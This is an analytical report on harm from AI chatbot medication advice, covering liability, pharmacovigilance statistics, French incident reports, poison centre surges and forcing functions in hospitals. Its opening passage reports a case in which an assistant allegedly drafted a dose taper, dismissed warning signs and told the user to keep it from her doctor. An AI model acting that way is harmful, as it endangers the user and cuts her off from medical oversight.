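One well-documented case can be enough to show that a type of harm is possible. If Wan's logs are as reported, they also show the steps involved. A user proposed taking less of a medicine, the assistant drafted a schedule, and when warning signs appeared, it explained them away and kept her from telling a doctor. A better answer at any of these steps might have interrupted the process.

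But a handful of cases can't show how often this happens. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice. Not all of them ask about doses, and it isn't known how many do or how many are harmed. Wan's parents found the conversations on her phone after she died. If she had deleted them, her death would probably have been recorded as SUDEP.

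Some deaths will also follow a conversation by chance. If the 230 million people had a death rate of 0.5% a year (again an invented figure), about 22,000 of them would die within a week of asking, even if every answer were perfect. A family that finds a bad answer on the person's phone may blame it for a death that would have happened anyway.

The cases that become public are a biased sample. Newspapers prefer young victims and shocking quotations, and lawyers prefer serious harm, good records and a defendant that can pay. The Lanier Law Firm's *OpenAI Suicide Lawsuit* advertises that the firm is taking new clients for suits over chatbots and suicide. An elderly man who asks a chatbot one question, takes too much warfarin, bleeds and recovers is unlikely to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. People whom a chatbot has helped are also unlikely to appear, though doctors who study AI told OPB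 that AI has sometimes given lifesaving advice.

Press reports also overlap, so counting articles would exaggerate the number of patients. The AI Incident Database has five reports on the bromide poisoning, all about the same man. It also lists one of them, the Times of India article, under the Hyderabad cases. France's medicines agency has described eight cases of its own, and the reporting of these did not depend on a family finding a lawyer.

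The cases also become public late. Nelson's parents sued nearly a year after his death, and Wan's after more than eight months. The man with bromide poisoning was in hospital in 2024, but his case report appeared in August 2025. By then the companies had usually moved on to other models. OpenAI is therefore right that these cases are poor evidence about its current models, but it still needs evidence for its claim that the new ones are better.

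### Should an assistant owe a pharmacist's duties?

Wan's parents argue that OpenAI could have prevented her death by making medical advice off-limits. Other lawyers would let assistants discuss medicines, but hold the companies to duties like those of a pharmacist. American courts once treated pharmacists as people who simply fill doctors' orders. Since the 1980s, several have required more of them, and each of these duties has a rough equivalent for an assistant:

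| Case | What the court expected of a pharmacy | The equivalent for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Riff v. Morgan Pharmacy (Pennsylvania, 1986) | To query a prescription with no maximum dose | State the daily limit, or ask for the details needed to work it out |
| Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin (Indiana, 1994) | To stop refilling a dangerous drug when a customer uses it much too fast | Respond to a pattern that gets worse over a long conversation |
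| Happel v. Wal-Mart (Illinois, 2002) | To warn of an allergy already on its computer | Warn of dangers that follow from what the user has already said |
| Cottam v. CVS (Massachusetts, 2002) | To give complete information once it has undertaken to inform | Avoid half-warnings that make a dangerous dose seem manageable |

The Happel case may be the most useful for families like Wan's. The pharmacy did not need to investigate its customer, because she had already told it about her allergy. Wan had likewise told ChatGPT about her epilepsy, her doses and her blank spells, so by this argument OpenAI can't claim in its defense that the chatbot lacked the facts.

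Supporters of this approach oppose a ban on medical answers because they think people would turn to forums and friends instead. That seems likely for some users, especially those who hide their drug use from doctors. But no published study appears to have examined where people go after a chatbot refuses to answer, or whether they come to more harm.

The main objection is that a chatbot lacks a pharmacist's clinical judgement. It can't see that a customer is drunk or confused, and it may miss things that a pharmacist would catch. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT found no interaction between the Covid drug Paxlovid and the heart medicine verapamil, although Paxlovid can raise verapamil to dangerous levels. Supporters reply that a chatbot should be compared with whatever the person would otherwise have used.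 This is a good answer for someone who could otherwise only ask a forum, but a weaker one for Wan, who had a specialist.

A pharmacist can also phone the doctor or refuse to hand over the tablets. A general chatbot usually can't phone the doctor, and it can't withhold medicine the user already has at home. Even under a new duty, a family would normally still have to prove that the user would have acted differently without the advice.

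Under American law, a drug company can usually meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor, who then advises the patient. Etkin and Joralemon argue that this rule works differently when a chatbot advises the patient directly, and that malpractice law may come to require doctors to ask patients whether AI has advised them about prescriptions. If a doctor had asked Wan this on 29 January, she might have mentioned the taper, but ChatGPT had allegedly advised her to keep it to herself.

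## Adverse event reports and poison centre calls

Medicines agencies collect spontaneous reports, which patients, clinicians and companies send in without anyone searching systematically for cases. The senders need only suspect harm, not prove it. France's agency has used such reports to describe eight cases of harm after AI advice. Poison centres keep separate records, and those in France have received many more calls since Google began answering searches with AI.

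### From one report to a signal

Suppose a family doctor in Toulouse sees a woman with liver damage who took too much paracetamol for a toothache. The doctor fills in a form on the French government's reporting website. The form goes to the regional pharmacovigilance centre, which monitors medicines for harm after they go on sale. A pharmacologist there phones for missing details, picks the MedDRA codes and judges how likely the medicine is to have caused the damage. The case then goes into the national database, and from there to the European and global ones. The woman could also file a report herself. If she complained to the manufacturer instead, its staff would write up the call, ask follow-up questions and send the case to the European database.

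In the United States, most reports reach the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through manufacturers, although anyone can report directly. The FDA has been merging its databases. According to IntuitionLabs, a software company that cites the agency, the seven old databases received roughly 6 million reports a year, and the FDA added device reports to the merged system in May 2026. Keeping medicine and device reports together should help with cases that involve both, such as an insulin overdose from a faulty pump. It will help much less with chatbots, because companies do not have to file device reports about products that are not devices.

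A signal is a pattern in the reports that suggests a new or changed risk and needs checking. Sometimes an assessor notices it after reading several similar cases, and sometimes software detects it. Specialists then read the cases closely, look for other evidence and decide what to do. ANSM (2024), the French medicines agency, gives the example of finasteride 1 mg, a hair-loss tablet whose boxes now carry warnings about side effects and a QR code that links to more information. A chatbot's answer has no packaging on which to print a warning, and a warning about chatbots in the paracetamol leaflet would miss people who ask a chatbot instead of reading the leaflet.

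### The reporting odds ratio

A reporting database doesn't show how many people took each medicine, so it can't give the risk of a reaction. Analysts instead compare medicines with each other. In this invented example, they want to know whether a new antibiotic harms the liver:

| | Reports of liver injury | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| New antibiotic | 30 | 970 |
| All other medicines | 1,000 | 198,000 |

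The reporting odds ratio divides the odds of liver injury among the antibiotic's reports by the odds among all the others:

(30 ÷ 970) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 198,000) = 6.1

To allow for chance, analysts calculate a 95% confidence interval. They take the natural logarithm of the ratio, add and subtract 1.96 × √(1/30 + 1/970 + 1/1,000 + 1/198,000), and exponentiate both results. Here the interval is 4.2 to 8.9. A common rule is to flag a medicine and reaction as a pair if the lower end is above 1 and there are at least three reports, so this pair would qualify.

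The ratio works well for choosing which cases to read first when the suspect is a medicine. A ratio of 6.1 does not mean that the antibiotic makes liver injury six times as likely. It may be high because doctors are watching a new medicine more closely, or because a news story prompted patients to report.

### Why the ratio misses an assistant

The rows of the table are medicines, so it has no row for a chatbot. Suppose a database holds 10,000 reports about paracetamol, of which 400 describe an accidental overdose, and 990,000 reports about other medicines, of which 4,000 do. The reporting odds ratio for paracetamol and accidental overdose is 10.3, with an interval from 9.2 to 11.4. This ratio would surprise nobody, because people have long taken too much paracetamol by accident. If a chatbot causes eight more overdoses that are reported, the ratio rises to 10.5. No analyst would notice the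 change, and it would be smaller still if the eight cases involved several medicines.

One obvious remedy is to treat the assistant as if it were the medicine, but the standard forms have no field for recording whether the dose came from an assistant. Even with such a field, the result could mislead. Suppose eight reports mention an assistant and six of them are dosing errors, compared with 5,000 of 100,000 other reports. The odds ratio is 57, and the lower bound of its 95% confidence interval is above 11, which would look like overwhelming evidence against assistants.

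People who report an adverse event mostly mention a chatbot when they blame it for the dose. A man who asked ChatGPT about his antibiotic, got the right answer and then developed a rash has no reason to mention it. His report would be wrongly counted as one with no assistant use, as would many others like it. For a fair comparison, the form would have to ask everyone whether they had used an assistant, including people who took the correct dose.

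### Eight cases in France

On 25 November 2026, the French medicines agency ANSM warned in its notice *Médicaments et traitements* that AI advice about medicines can be dangerous. The agency had received eight reports since 2024 of incidents after people used AI, one of which led to a hospital stay, as What's Up Doc's *Surdosages, erreurs de traduction... Quand l'IA se trompe sur les médicaments* (2026) also notes. Claereboudt's *Surdosages, erreurs médicamenteuses* (2026) attributes most of the adverse effects to dosing errors.

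Chauvin (2026), in *Automédication par l'intelligence artificielle*, describes people who took too much paracetamol, a pregnant woman who took too much of a migraine medicine on a chatbot's recommendation, and a patient who got the wrong product because of a bad automatic translation of a prescription. The last case is a medication error but not a dosing error, and is the only one described in which a professional may have had a chance to catch the mistake. Yaktu's *L'ANSM recense huit incidents liés à des conseils médicaux* (2026), a digest of French press coverage written with AI tools, also mentions antibiotics.

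The press accounts name the medicines but not the doses, so a reader can't distinguish a woman who took one extra migraine tablet from one who took ten. The severity of most cases is also unclear. Chauvin's headline refers to serious poisonings, but seven of the eight people apparently did not need a hospital stay.

The patients were between 17 and 89 years old. Nearly half, three or four people, were 17 or 18, which is old enough to take medicines without a parent's help. Many paracetamol overdoses at that age are deliberate, so assessors would need to know what these patients intended before calling the overdoses errors. The conversations would help, but it is unclear from the accounts whether the agency obtained any.

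Nearly all the dosing errors described involve taking too much. In two of the cases that became public elsewhere, Bowen Wan's and the Hyderabad transplant patient's, the danger came from stopping a medicine. This difference may reflect how errors are reported more than how chatbots behave. A doctor who sees a paracetamol overdose will ask how it happened, but if a patient stops taking an epilepsy drug and has a seizure, the doctor may simply attribute it to the epilepsy.

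Three months earlier, Barus, de Canecaude, Schiro and colleagues (2026) had published *When generative AI goes off the rails*, about AI that leads to adverse drug reactions, in the French journal *Therapies*. They work at regional pharmacovigilance centres in Toulouse, Lille, Paris, Lyon and Saint-Étienne. Those centres feed the national database, so adding any patients they describe to the agency's eight could count some people twice. Because five centres were involved, the topic is unlikely to reflect only one assessor's interest in asking about chatbots.

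### What eight reports could stand for

Jonniaux (2026) points out in *L'ANSM lance une alerte après plusieurs erreurs médicales liées à l'IA* that the true number of cases could be much higher. Doctors and patients report only a small share of the reactions they see. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

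The highest estimate of under-reporting here comes from France. In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions in general practice*, Moride and colleagues (1997) found that only about one in 24,400 of the reactions that family doctors around Bordeaux saw was reported to the regional centre. The count included trivial reactions, such as an upset stomach, that few doctors would report.

Dividing eight by each of these reporting rates gives very different totals:

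| Share of cases reported | Total implied by eight reports |
|---|---|
| 18% | 44 |
| 6% (the median) | 133 |
| 2% | 400 |
| One in 24,400 | About 195,000 |

None of these totals is a sound estimate. The studies measured how often people report reactions to medicines, but the French agency can count a case only if the report also mentions an AI. If people report 6% of cases and a tenth of those reports mention the chatbot (an invented share), the eight cases imply a total of about 1,300 instead of 133. People are also more likely to report a severe reaction, such as a liver injury treated in hospital, than a day of nausea at home, so a single multiplier can't be right for all eight cases.

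With so few reports, chance also affects the estimate. Eight reports are compatible with a long-run average of about 3.5 to 16 over the same period, which gives a range of 58 to 263 at the median reporting rate. Scaling up also multiplies any mistakes in the original count. If four of the eight people would have taken the same dose without the chatbot, the estimate falls from 133 to 67.

The notice will probably change how often people report. Doctors who read it may start asking about chatbots, and patients may realise that the agency wants these reports. If the agency receives 30 reports in 2027, more people may have been harmed, more may have reported harm, or both.

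The notice establishes that there were at least eight suspected cases. Even the largest plausible total would be hard to see in ordinary hospital statistics. The French IATROSTAT study estimated that adverse drug reactions led to about 212,500 hospital stays in 2018. At that annual rate, 400 chatbot cases since 2024 would make up less than 0.1% of such stays over the same period, even if every case had led to a hospital stay.

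Calculating a rate would also require a French denominator. OpenAI's latest figure, which Chauvin cites, is more than 300 million people a week, but it counts people worldwide who ask health questions of any kind.

### The surge in calls to poison centres

Google launched AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries that appear above the ordinary search results, in France on 23 July 2026. Noovo Info's *Manger du moisi, c’est grave?* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, reports that activity at the Paris poison centre then rose abruptly, at times by more than 100%, according to its head, Jérôme Langrand. The centre is one of eight in France and handles about 40,000 poisonings a year, from Paris and its region, French Guiana and the French Caribbean.

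| Centre | Rise in calls, July and August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Marseille | 78% |
| Bordeaux | 51% |
| Lyon | 33% |
| Toulouse | 22% |

By late November, the rise in calls in Marseille had reached 140%, though this may be less of an acceleration than it seems. AI Overviews were available for only 40 of the 62 days in July and August. If all of Marseille's extra calls came after the launch, the rise over those 40 days was already about 120%.

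The timing suggests that AI Overviews were the main cause, and callers' accounts support this. Langrand said that in at least half the calls, people mention having consulted Google or ChatGPT. Some apologise for phoning about something that seems harmless, but explain that the AI frightened them and gave them the number. That share is also consistent with a doubling of calls, since half the calls would then be extra. But people were already searching the web first long before July, so not every caller who mentions Google phoned because of an AI answer.

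It is less clear why the rise was more than three times as large in Marseille as in Toulouse, even though the launch was national. Perhaps the AI answers included some centres' phone numbers more often than others'. The centres could check this by recording which number each caller saw and where.

Many of these callers had not been poisoned. One asked about eating a yoghurt a day past its date, and another about a salad that contained a slug. The same nurses also take calls about overdoses of Doliprane, a French brand of paracetamol, and about children who have swallowed soap. The surge is therefore mostly evidence of worry and of AI tools referring people to poison centres, not of more people taking wrong doses.

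Staff code every call, so the centres could use existing data to separate worry from harm. Suppose a centre took 1,000 calls in a month last year, and 300 of the callers had symptoms or needed treatment. If it now takes 2,000 calls and 310 of the callers are ill, nearly all of the extra calls are from people who are worried but not ill. If 600 are ill, the number of ill callers has doubled, which is more serious. A modest rise in ill callers might be a good sign, if AI answers are persuading poisoned people to phone when they would once have stayed at home.

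Until someone publishes that breakdown, the surge makes poison centre calls weaker evidence of dosing harm. More calls about paracetamol could mean more overdoses, or just more parents phoning because they saw advice to do so in their search results. A researcher who compared paracetamol calls before and after July would probably find a large increase, and could easily mistake it for a rise in poisonings caused by chatbots.

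The calls may also cause harm by delaying more urgent ones. The Marseille centre gets 40 calls an hour between 6.30 pm and 10 pm. If each takes five minutes (an invented figure), three people working without a break could not keep up. At night, one person is on duty. Emergency doctors use the same line when a patient in a coma urgently needs an antidote, and Katharina Von Fabeck, the centre's head, warned that waiting could have serious consequences for these patients. AFP does not report that anyone has been harmed this way. If it happened, whoever reported the case would probably describe the delayed antidote but not the question about yoghurt that held up the doctor's call.

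Two doctors have left the Paris centre's rota. In October, the French association of poison centres asked the health ministry for an extra €2 million a year, and the ministry said it was studying solutions. The centres are considering a recorded message that asks people without symptoms to call back in office hours. They would also like AI tools to stop always recommending a call. A French doctor wrote to Google, Mistral and the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude to ask for better answers, but had received no reply when AFP published its story.

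AI companies would have to be careful about making assistants recommend poison centres less often. A parent who has given a child three times the right dose of paracetamol should call one, and the assistant might no longer say so. The better fix is for the assistant to ask what was swallowed, how much and by whom, and to recommend a call only when the answers warrant it.

Belgium's national poison centre has changed its website in response to the same kind of problem, though Von Fabeck said it was too early to know whether this had worked. No other country appears to have published comparable figures. American centres publish annual totals, but these are poorly suited to detecting an abrupt change. Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, so monthly call counts from that spring and summer would be a useful comparison with France.

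### Who must report what

Both the French cases and the poison centre figures depend on people who chose to speak up. Some companies have no choice, because the law requires them to report harm. The main duties in late 2026 are these:

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine makers | For most prescription medicines, serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days and others in periodic reports | Serious suspected reactions within 15 days, others within 90 days |
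| Device makers | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions within 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed | Serious incidents within 15 days, 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious public health threat |
| Hospitals and clinicians | Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices. Federal law leaves most reports about medicines voluntary | National law decides. France requires doctors and pharmacists, among others, to report suspected reactions to medicines |
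| Companies behind general chatbots | No federal duty to report harm from a wrong dose | Providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office |

Suppose a Frenchman takes too much paracetamol on a chatbot's advice and damages his liver. If the hospital tells the manufacturer, the manufacturer must report the case within 15 days, because European law counts harm from overdoses and errors as adverse reactions. The manufacturer had no part in the advice and has no access to the conversation. The AI company may have the whole conversation on its servers, but no medicines law requires it to report anything.

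Device law would apply if the chatbot were a medical device, which in both the United States and the European Union depends largely on what the company intends the product to do. OpenAI's terms rule out diagnosis and treatment, which helps keep ChatGPT outside the definition even if millions of people use it for those purposes. American law also exempts some software for clinicians if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A dosing tool that shows doctors its sources might therefore be exempt from device reporting too, although doctors don't always check those sources.

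AI laws cover part of the gap. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones, to report serious incidents without undue delay. Under the Act, these include deaths and serious harm to health that an AI system causes directly or indirectly. On a plain reading, a fatal overdose after advice from ChatGPT could qualify. The European Commission could not fine companies for ignoring this duty until August 2026.

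This duty is much narrower than a medicine maker's. It applies only if the company learns of the harm, and a patient in intensive care is unlikely to report it to OpenAI. An overdose that leads to a night of vomiting would probably not count as serious. Makers of smaller models are exempt, as are developers who build dosing apps on someone else's model, unless other rules apply. The reports go to AI regulators, who have no particular expertise in judging whether a dose caused an injury. The Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk AI systems, but answering general questions about medicines isn't on its list of high-risk uses.

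The gap is wider in the United States. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. One patient's overdose after an ordinary wrong answer fits neither category. If an American told OpenAI that ChatGPT's advice had put her in hospital, the company could investigate the conversation and fix the model without telling any regulator.

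A simple way to close the gap would be to give AI companies a reporting duty like the one medicine makers already have. When a user or doctor told a company about serious harm after advice on a medicine, the company would have 15 days to send the medicines agency the conversation, the model version and whatever it knew about the outcome. The main objection is privacy, since people tell chatbots things they would not tell a manufacturer. The company might therefore need the user's consent. Companies would also receive many complaints in which the advice was unrelated to the harm. Medicine makers have the same problem, and agencies manage it by asking for reports of suspected harm and assessing the cause themselves.

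### Voluntary AI incident databases

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, while the OECD's monitor gathers incidents mainly from the news. Their main advantage is that they organise cases by AI system. If a chatbot gives wrong doses of ten different medicines, a medicines agency may have one report under each medicine and see no pattern. In these databases, all ten could appear together under the chatbot's name. They can also include near misses and attacks that harmed nobody, which medicines agencies rarely hear about.

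Most of their entries are based on press articles, so they seldom include a dose, a blood test or an assessment of what else could have caused the harm. Counting the entries can overstate the number of patients, but it can also understate it, because one article about the French notice would cover eight people.

ECRI's problem reporting network, which began accepting AI errors in August 2026, may do better on the medical side because its staff investigate healthcare incidents, but it is less likely to hear from a parent at home. Medicines agencies could fill some of these gaps by publishing a short anonymous entry for each AI case, with the medicine, dose, outcome and name of the assistant. The French agency could do this quickly because it has only eight cases, although it would have to leave out details that might identify someone, such as age or town.

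## What forcing functions have achieved in medicine

A forcing function is a design feature that makes an unsafe action impossible, or impossible without a deliberate extra step. It is meant to prevent a wrong dose, whereas medicines agencies and poison centres usually hear about one after someone has taken it. For example, a nurse using an ordinary syringe can mistakenly inject a medicine meant for a feeding tube into a vein, but the tip of an ENFit syringe, made for feeding tubes, does not fit the tubing of a drip. Hospital software can have forcing functions too. A hard stop blocks an order, while a soft stop warns the user but lets them continue.

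### The ranking of safety measures

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an affiliate of ECRI, puts forcing functions at the top of its ranking of safety measures. The table follows ECRI's *Implement High-Leverage and Layered Risk-Reduction Strategies Using ISMP’s Hierarchy of Effectiveness*, from the strongest measures to the weakest:

| Strength | Measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
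| High | Forcing functions | Software that does not let anyone change the route of vincristine, a cancer drug for injection into a vein |
| High | Barriers and fail-safes | Tubing that stops the flow when someone takes it out of the pump |
| High | Automation and computerisation | Barcode scanning before a nurse gives a medicine |
| Medium | Standardisation | Recording weight only in grams or kilograms |
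| Medium | Redundancies | An independent second check of a high-alert medicine |
| Medium | Warnings, reminders and checklists | A soft stop on an infusion pump |
| Low | Rules and policies | A rule that two people must check children's medicines |
| Low | Training | A safety course for new staff |
| Low | Available information | A subscription to a drug reference |
| Low | Telling people to be more careful | A reminder to read the label |

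Forcing functions are used because even well-trained people forget, get interrupted and make slips. If a nurse remembers a safety rule 99% of the time (an invented figure), the nurse will forget it about 100 times over 10,000 doses. A syringe that does not fit the drip works equally well when the nurse is tired or forgets the rule.

Strong measures usually cost more and take longer to set up, which is one reason hospitals often settle for a training session. ECRI recommends combining measures from several levels because a single measure is rarely enough.

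### How good the evidence for the ranking is

The ranking is plausible, but little evidence from medicine supports it. The Institute of Medicine's *Preventing Medication Errors* (2007) found that most proposed preventive measures were based on expert opinion.

The best evidence for forcing functions comes from workplaces outside medicine. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies of measures such as machine guards, safety campaigns and training. Engineering changes reduced injuries more than other approaches, especially when workers did not have to decide whether to use them. Training did little unless employers combined it with other measures. But a guard against overdoses is much harder to build than a guard on a saw, because a dose of morphine that is right for one patient could kill another.

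In *Effective interventions and implementation strategies to reduce adverse drug events*, Mills, Neily and colleagues examined 993 actions that American veterans' hospitals planned after investigating medication problems. They asked the hospitals' safety managers which actions had worked. Adding alerts or forcing functions to medication ordering was associated with better reported results, while training was associated with worse ones.

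The correlations were tiny, at 0.10 and −0.12. The managers were also rating their own hospitals' efforts, and hospitals may turn to training when they have no better idea how to fix a problem. Because the study grouped alerts with forcing functions, it can't show that forcing functions work better than alerts.

Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, are more sceptical. They classified 42 safety measures planned by teams in four British hospitals, using a ranking from the American agency for workplace safety research. Thirty-five counted as weak and only one as strong. The researchers suspect that the ranking is a poor guide for healthcare, though the result could also mean that hospitals choose poor measures. The ranking treats all training alike, for instance, whether it is a dull lecture or a realistic rehearsal with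 the whole team. In their view, the fit between a measure and the hazard matters more. If nurses make errors because nobody has shown them how to use a new pump, showing them may be the best solution.

The rankings also differ. Liberati and colleagues' version puts forcing functions in the middle. AHRQ's *Event Investigation and Analysis Guide*, from the US agency for healthcare quality, lists standardised equipment among the stronger actions, while ISMP rates standardisation as medium. A ranking is a sensible place to start looking for ideas, but a measure's position in it is not evidence that the measure works. Studies of the measures themselves are a better guide to that.

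### Computerised ordering

When doctors order medicines on a computer, the software can require a dose, a route and a frequency, and can compare the dose with a usual range. Typed orders also remove the problem of bad handwriting. Bates and colleagues (1998), in *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention*, compared six units of a large American hospital before and after it introduced such a system. They counted serious errors that nobody caught in time, meaning errors that harmed a patient or could have done so.

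| Events per 1,000 patient-days | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious errors that reached a patient | 10.7 | 4.86 | −55% |
| Errors that caused harm | 4.69 | 3.88 | −17% |
| Errors that could have caused harm but did not | 5.99 | 0.98 | −84% |

Nearly all of the often-quoted 55% improvement was in errors that had harmed nobody. The 17% fall in actual harm could easily be chance (p = 0.37). Harmful errors made up 44% of the total before the change and 80% afterwards. The software may have been best at catching the less dangerous errors, or the study may have been too small to show its effect on harm. The hospital also changed the role of pharmacists in a randomly chosen half of the units, which brought no further benefit.

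Later studies are more encouraging about harm. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* pooled 16 studies of hospitals that had replaced paper orders with computerized ones. Medication errors fell by 54%. Preventable harm fell by 53% (95% confidence interval 29% to 69%) in the six studies that measured it. But 13 of the 16 studies compared the same hospital before and after the change, so other improvements made at the same time may explain part of the fall. The analysis also left out studies of children, whose doses are often the hardest to calculate.

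Results in intensive care have been less consistent. *Medication Errors in Intensive Care Units* describes five early studies. Three found fewer errors after computerised ordering and two found more. The increases probably occurred because the systems offered preset options, which staff sometimes ignored or bypassed.

### Pumps with dose limits and a weekly default

An ordinary infusion pump runs at whatever rate someone enters. APSF (2003), an American foundation for safety in anaesthesia, describes a case in which someone programmed nitroglycerin, a heart medicine, in micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of micrograms per minute. The pump multiplied the dose by the patient's weight and delivered 60 times the intended amount. A "smart" pump compares the rate with limits in its drug library. Nurses can override a soft limit by confirming the rate, but they cannot override a hard limit.

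Smart pumps should catch a sixtyfold error, but in the best-known trial their dose feedback did not measurably reduce serious medication errors. *A controlled trial of smart infusion pumps to improve medication safety* (2005) compared alternating eight-week periods with the feedback on and off, and found 219 medication errors over 744 admissions. Nurses often bypassed the drug library or overrode its warnings, so the trial shows little about what the limits would achieve if nurses could not avoid them.

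Even a pump that everyone uses properly will miss many errors. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* reports a survey of infusions across one hospital that found 37 wrong rates and 14 wrong medicines. The surveyors estimated that smart pumps without a link to the hospital's other systems would have prevented only one of these errors. If the doctor orders 5 ml an hour and the nurse enters 8, both rates may be within the pump's limits. The pump can detect the mistake only if it receives the order.

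*The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* is more favourable and cites one study in which reported infusion errors fell by 70%. Reported errors are a weak measure, though, because they also fall when staff stop reporting them.

Methotrexate, which arthritis patients take weekly, has a simpler safeguard. Some cancer patients need it daily, so software can't forbid daily doses. ISMP recommends that ordering systems default to weekly doses for the tablets. If a doctor changes this to "daily", a hard stop should require them to confirm that the patient has a suitable cancer diagnosis. The recommendation dates from the first edition of ISMP's best practices for hospitals in 2014, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *15 hospital best practices for medication safety*.

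This forcing function is well designed because it adds no work to the usual order and very little to the rare one. But no trial seems to have shown how many overdoses it prevents. It also can't help a patient who collects a correct weekly prescription but takes the tablets daily by mistake.

### Syringes and smaller packs at home

In homes, where there is no ordering software, equipment and packaging can still make errors less likely. Yin, Parker and Sanders (2016), in *Liquid medication errors and dosing tools*, randomly assigned 2,110 parents of children aged eight or under, at clinics in three American states, to five groups with different combinations of units on the label and the measuring tool. Each parent measured 2.5, 5 and 7.5 ml with a cup and with two oral syringes, one marked every 0.2 ml and the other every 0.5 ml.

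Parents measuring liquid medication for children got 25.3% of the doses wrong, and 68% of those errors were overdoses, according to Healio's *Dosing errors persist in liquid medication for children* (2016). About 84% of parents made at least one error in nine attempts, and 21% measured more than double the dose at least once.

The error rate was 43% with the cup and 16.7% with the finer syringe. Errors were about two and a half times as common with the cup, so Citeline's *Liquid Dosing Accuracy Four-Times Better With Oral Syringes* exaggerates the difference. The odds of an error were nearly four times as high, but odds overstate a difference when errors are this common. The effect is still large for such a cheap device. An oral syringe is only a weak forcing function, because a parent can fill it to the wrong line or fill it twice. It also can't prevent an error if the parent has the wrong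 dose in mind.

The British limit on paracetamol packs is closer to a true barrier. Since September 1998, pharmacies have normally been limited to selling packs of 32 tablets, and other shops to packs of 16. At the usual 500 mg a tablet, the smaller pack contains 8 g, or two days' supply at the adult maximum. *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2013) compared deaths in England and Wales after the change with the number expected from the earlier trend.

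They estimated 17 fewer deaths every three months from suicide or undetermined intent (95% confidence interval 9 to 25), a fall of 43%, or 765 deaths over 11¼ years. A more cautious estimate, which assumed that deaths would not have kept rising without the law, still gave a fall of 35%. Including accidental poisonings raised the total to 990 fewer deaths.

The exact figures are open to doubt. Deaths from other drug poisonings also fell, by 25%, although adjusting for this hardly changed the result. Manufacturers had started to shrink their packs nine months before the law took effect. An analysis that moved the starting date back to allow for this still found a fall in deaths over the whole period, but no sudden drop at the start. Studies in Scotland found no effect. Registrations for liver transplants fell by 61%, but the fall was not significant under the cautious method, and the number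 of transplants did not clearly fall.

However, the explanation for the benefit is convincing. Many people who overdose do so on impulse, with whatever tablets are at home. Hospital visits for non-fatal paracetamol overdoses did not decline, but Hawton and colleagues had found earlier that people took fewer tablets. So the law probably saved lives by making overdoses smaller rather than less frequent. Most of these deaths were suicides, so the study is only indirect evidence about dosing errors. The law would not stop someone from taking two tablets too many each day for a week, because they could buy another pack.

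### When a barrier blocks the right treatment

A barrier can also keep patients from medicine they need. The blood thinner warfarin can cause serious bleeding when taken with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic sold as Bactrim or Septra. Strom and colleagues tested a "nearly hard stop" against this combination in a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals, published in 2010. The order went through only if the clinician confirmed that the patient needed both drugs, and the researchers deliberately made this step awkward, according to Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals.

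The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the new stop or to the existing practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them. Success meant that the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the group with the stop. In the other group, it happened in 20 of the 148 cases that would have triggered an alert (13.5%).

The hospitals' ethics board had at first objected to the trial because the stop seemed so clearly better that withholding it from the control group would be unethical. After about six months, the board ended the trial early because the stop had delayed or prevented treatment for four patients. According to Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, one patient got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient who needed it to prevent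 an infection never got it. Two others got warfarin one and three days late. None of the four appears to have come to harm.

The four patients were among only 52 for whom the stop fired. The trial did not measure how many bleeds the stop prevented, so it isn't known whether the delays outweighed the benefit. The alert's wording may have contributed to the delays. Its instruction for doctors with an urgent need for the antibiotic was to phone the pharmacy, but its only instruction for those ordering warfarin was to discontinue the antibiotic. A doctor whose patient needed both drugs could still phone the pharmacy, but the alert did not make this clear.

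The stop was also most effective in the first three months. Clinicians' response then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end.

### Why people ignore warnings

Hospitals could avoid these delays by using soft stops, but clinicians override most of them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review, cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug safety alerts. That range comes from a much older review, and good recent measurements seem to be scarce. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, from 2026, also takes its figure of up to 96% from earlier research.

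The 2026 study also cites a large healthcare system in which pop-up alerts about hospital patients appeared 53,106 times a month. Clinicians spent about 71 hours a month on them, or just under five seconds per alert, which is hardly long enough to recalculate a dose.

Clinicians who see too many irrelevant warnings stop reading them, which is known as alert fatigue. This is fairly reasonable when most alerts are false. In a hypothetical example, suppose one order in 1,000 is dangerous, and an alert appears for 95% of dangerous orders and 5% of safe ones. Among 100,000 orders, it will appear for 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 4,995 safe ones. Only about one alert in 54 is then correct, so a doctor who closes every alert unread will be right about 98% of the time.

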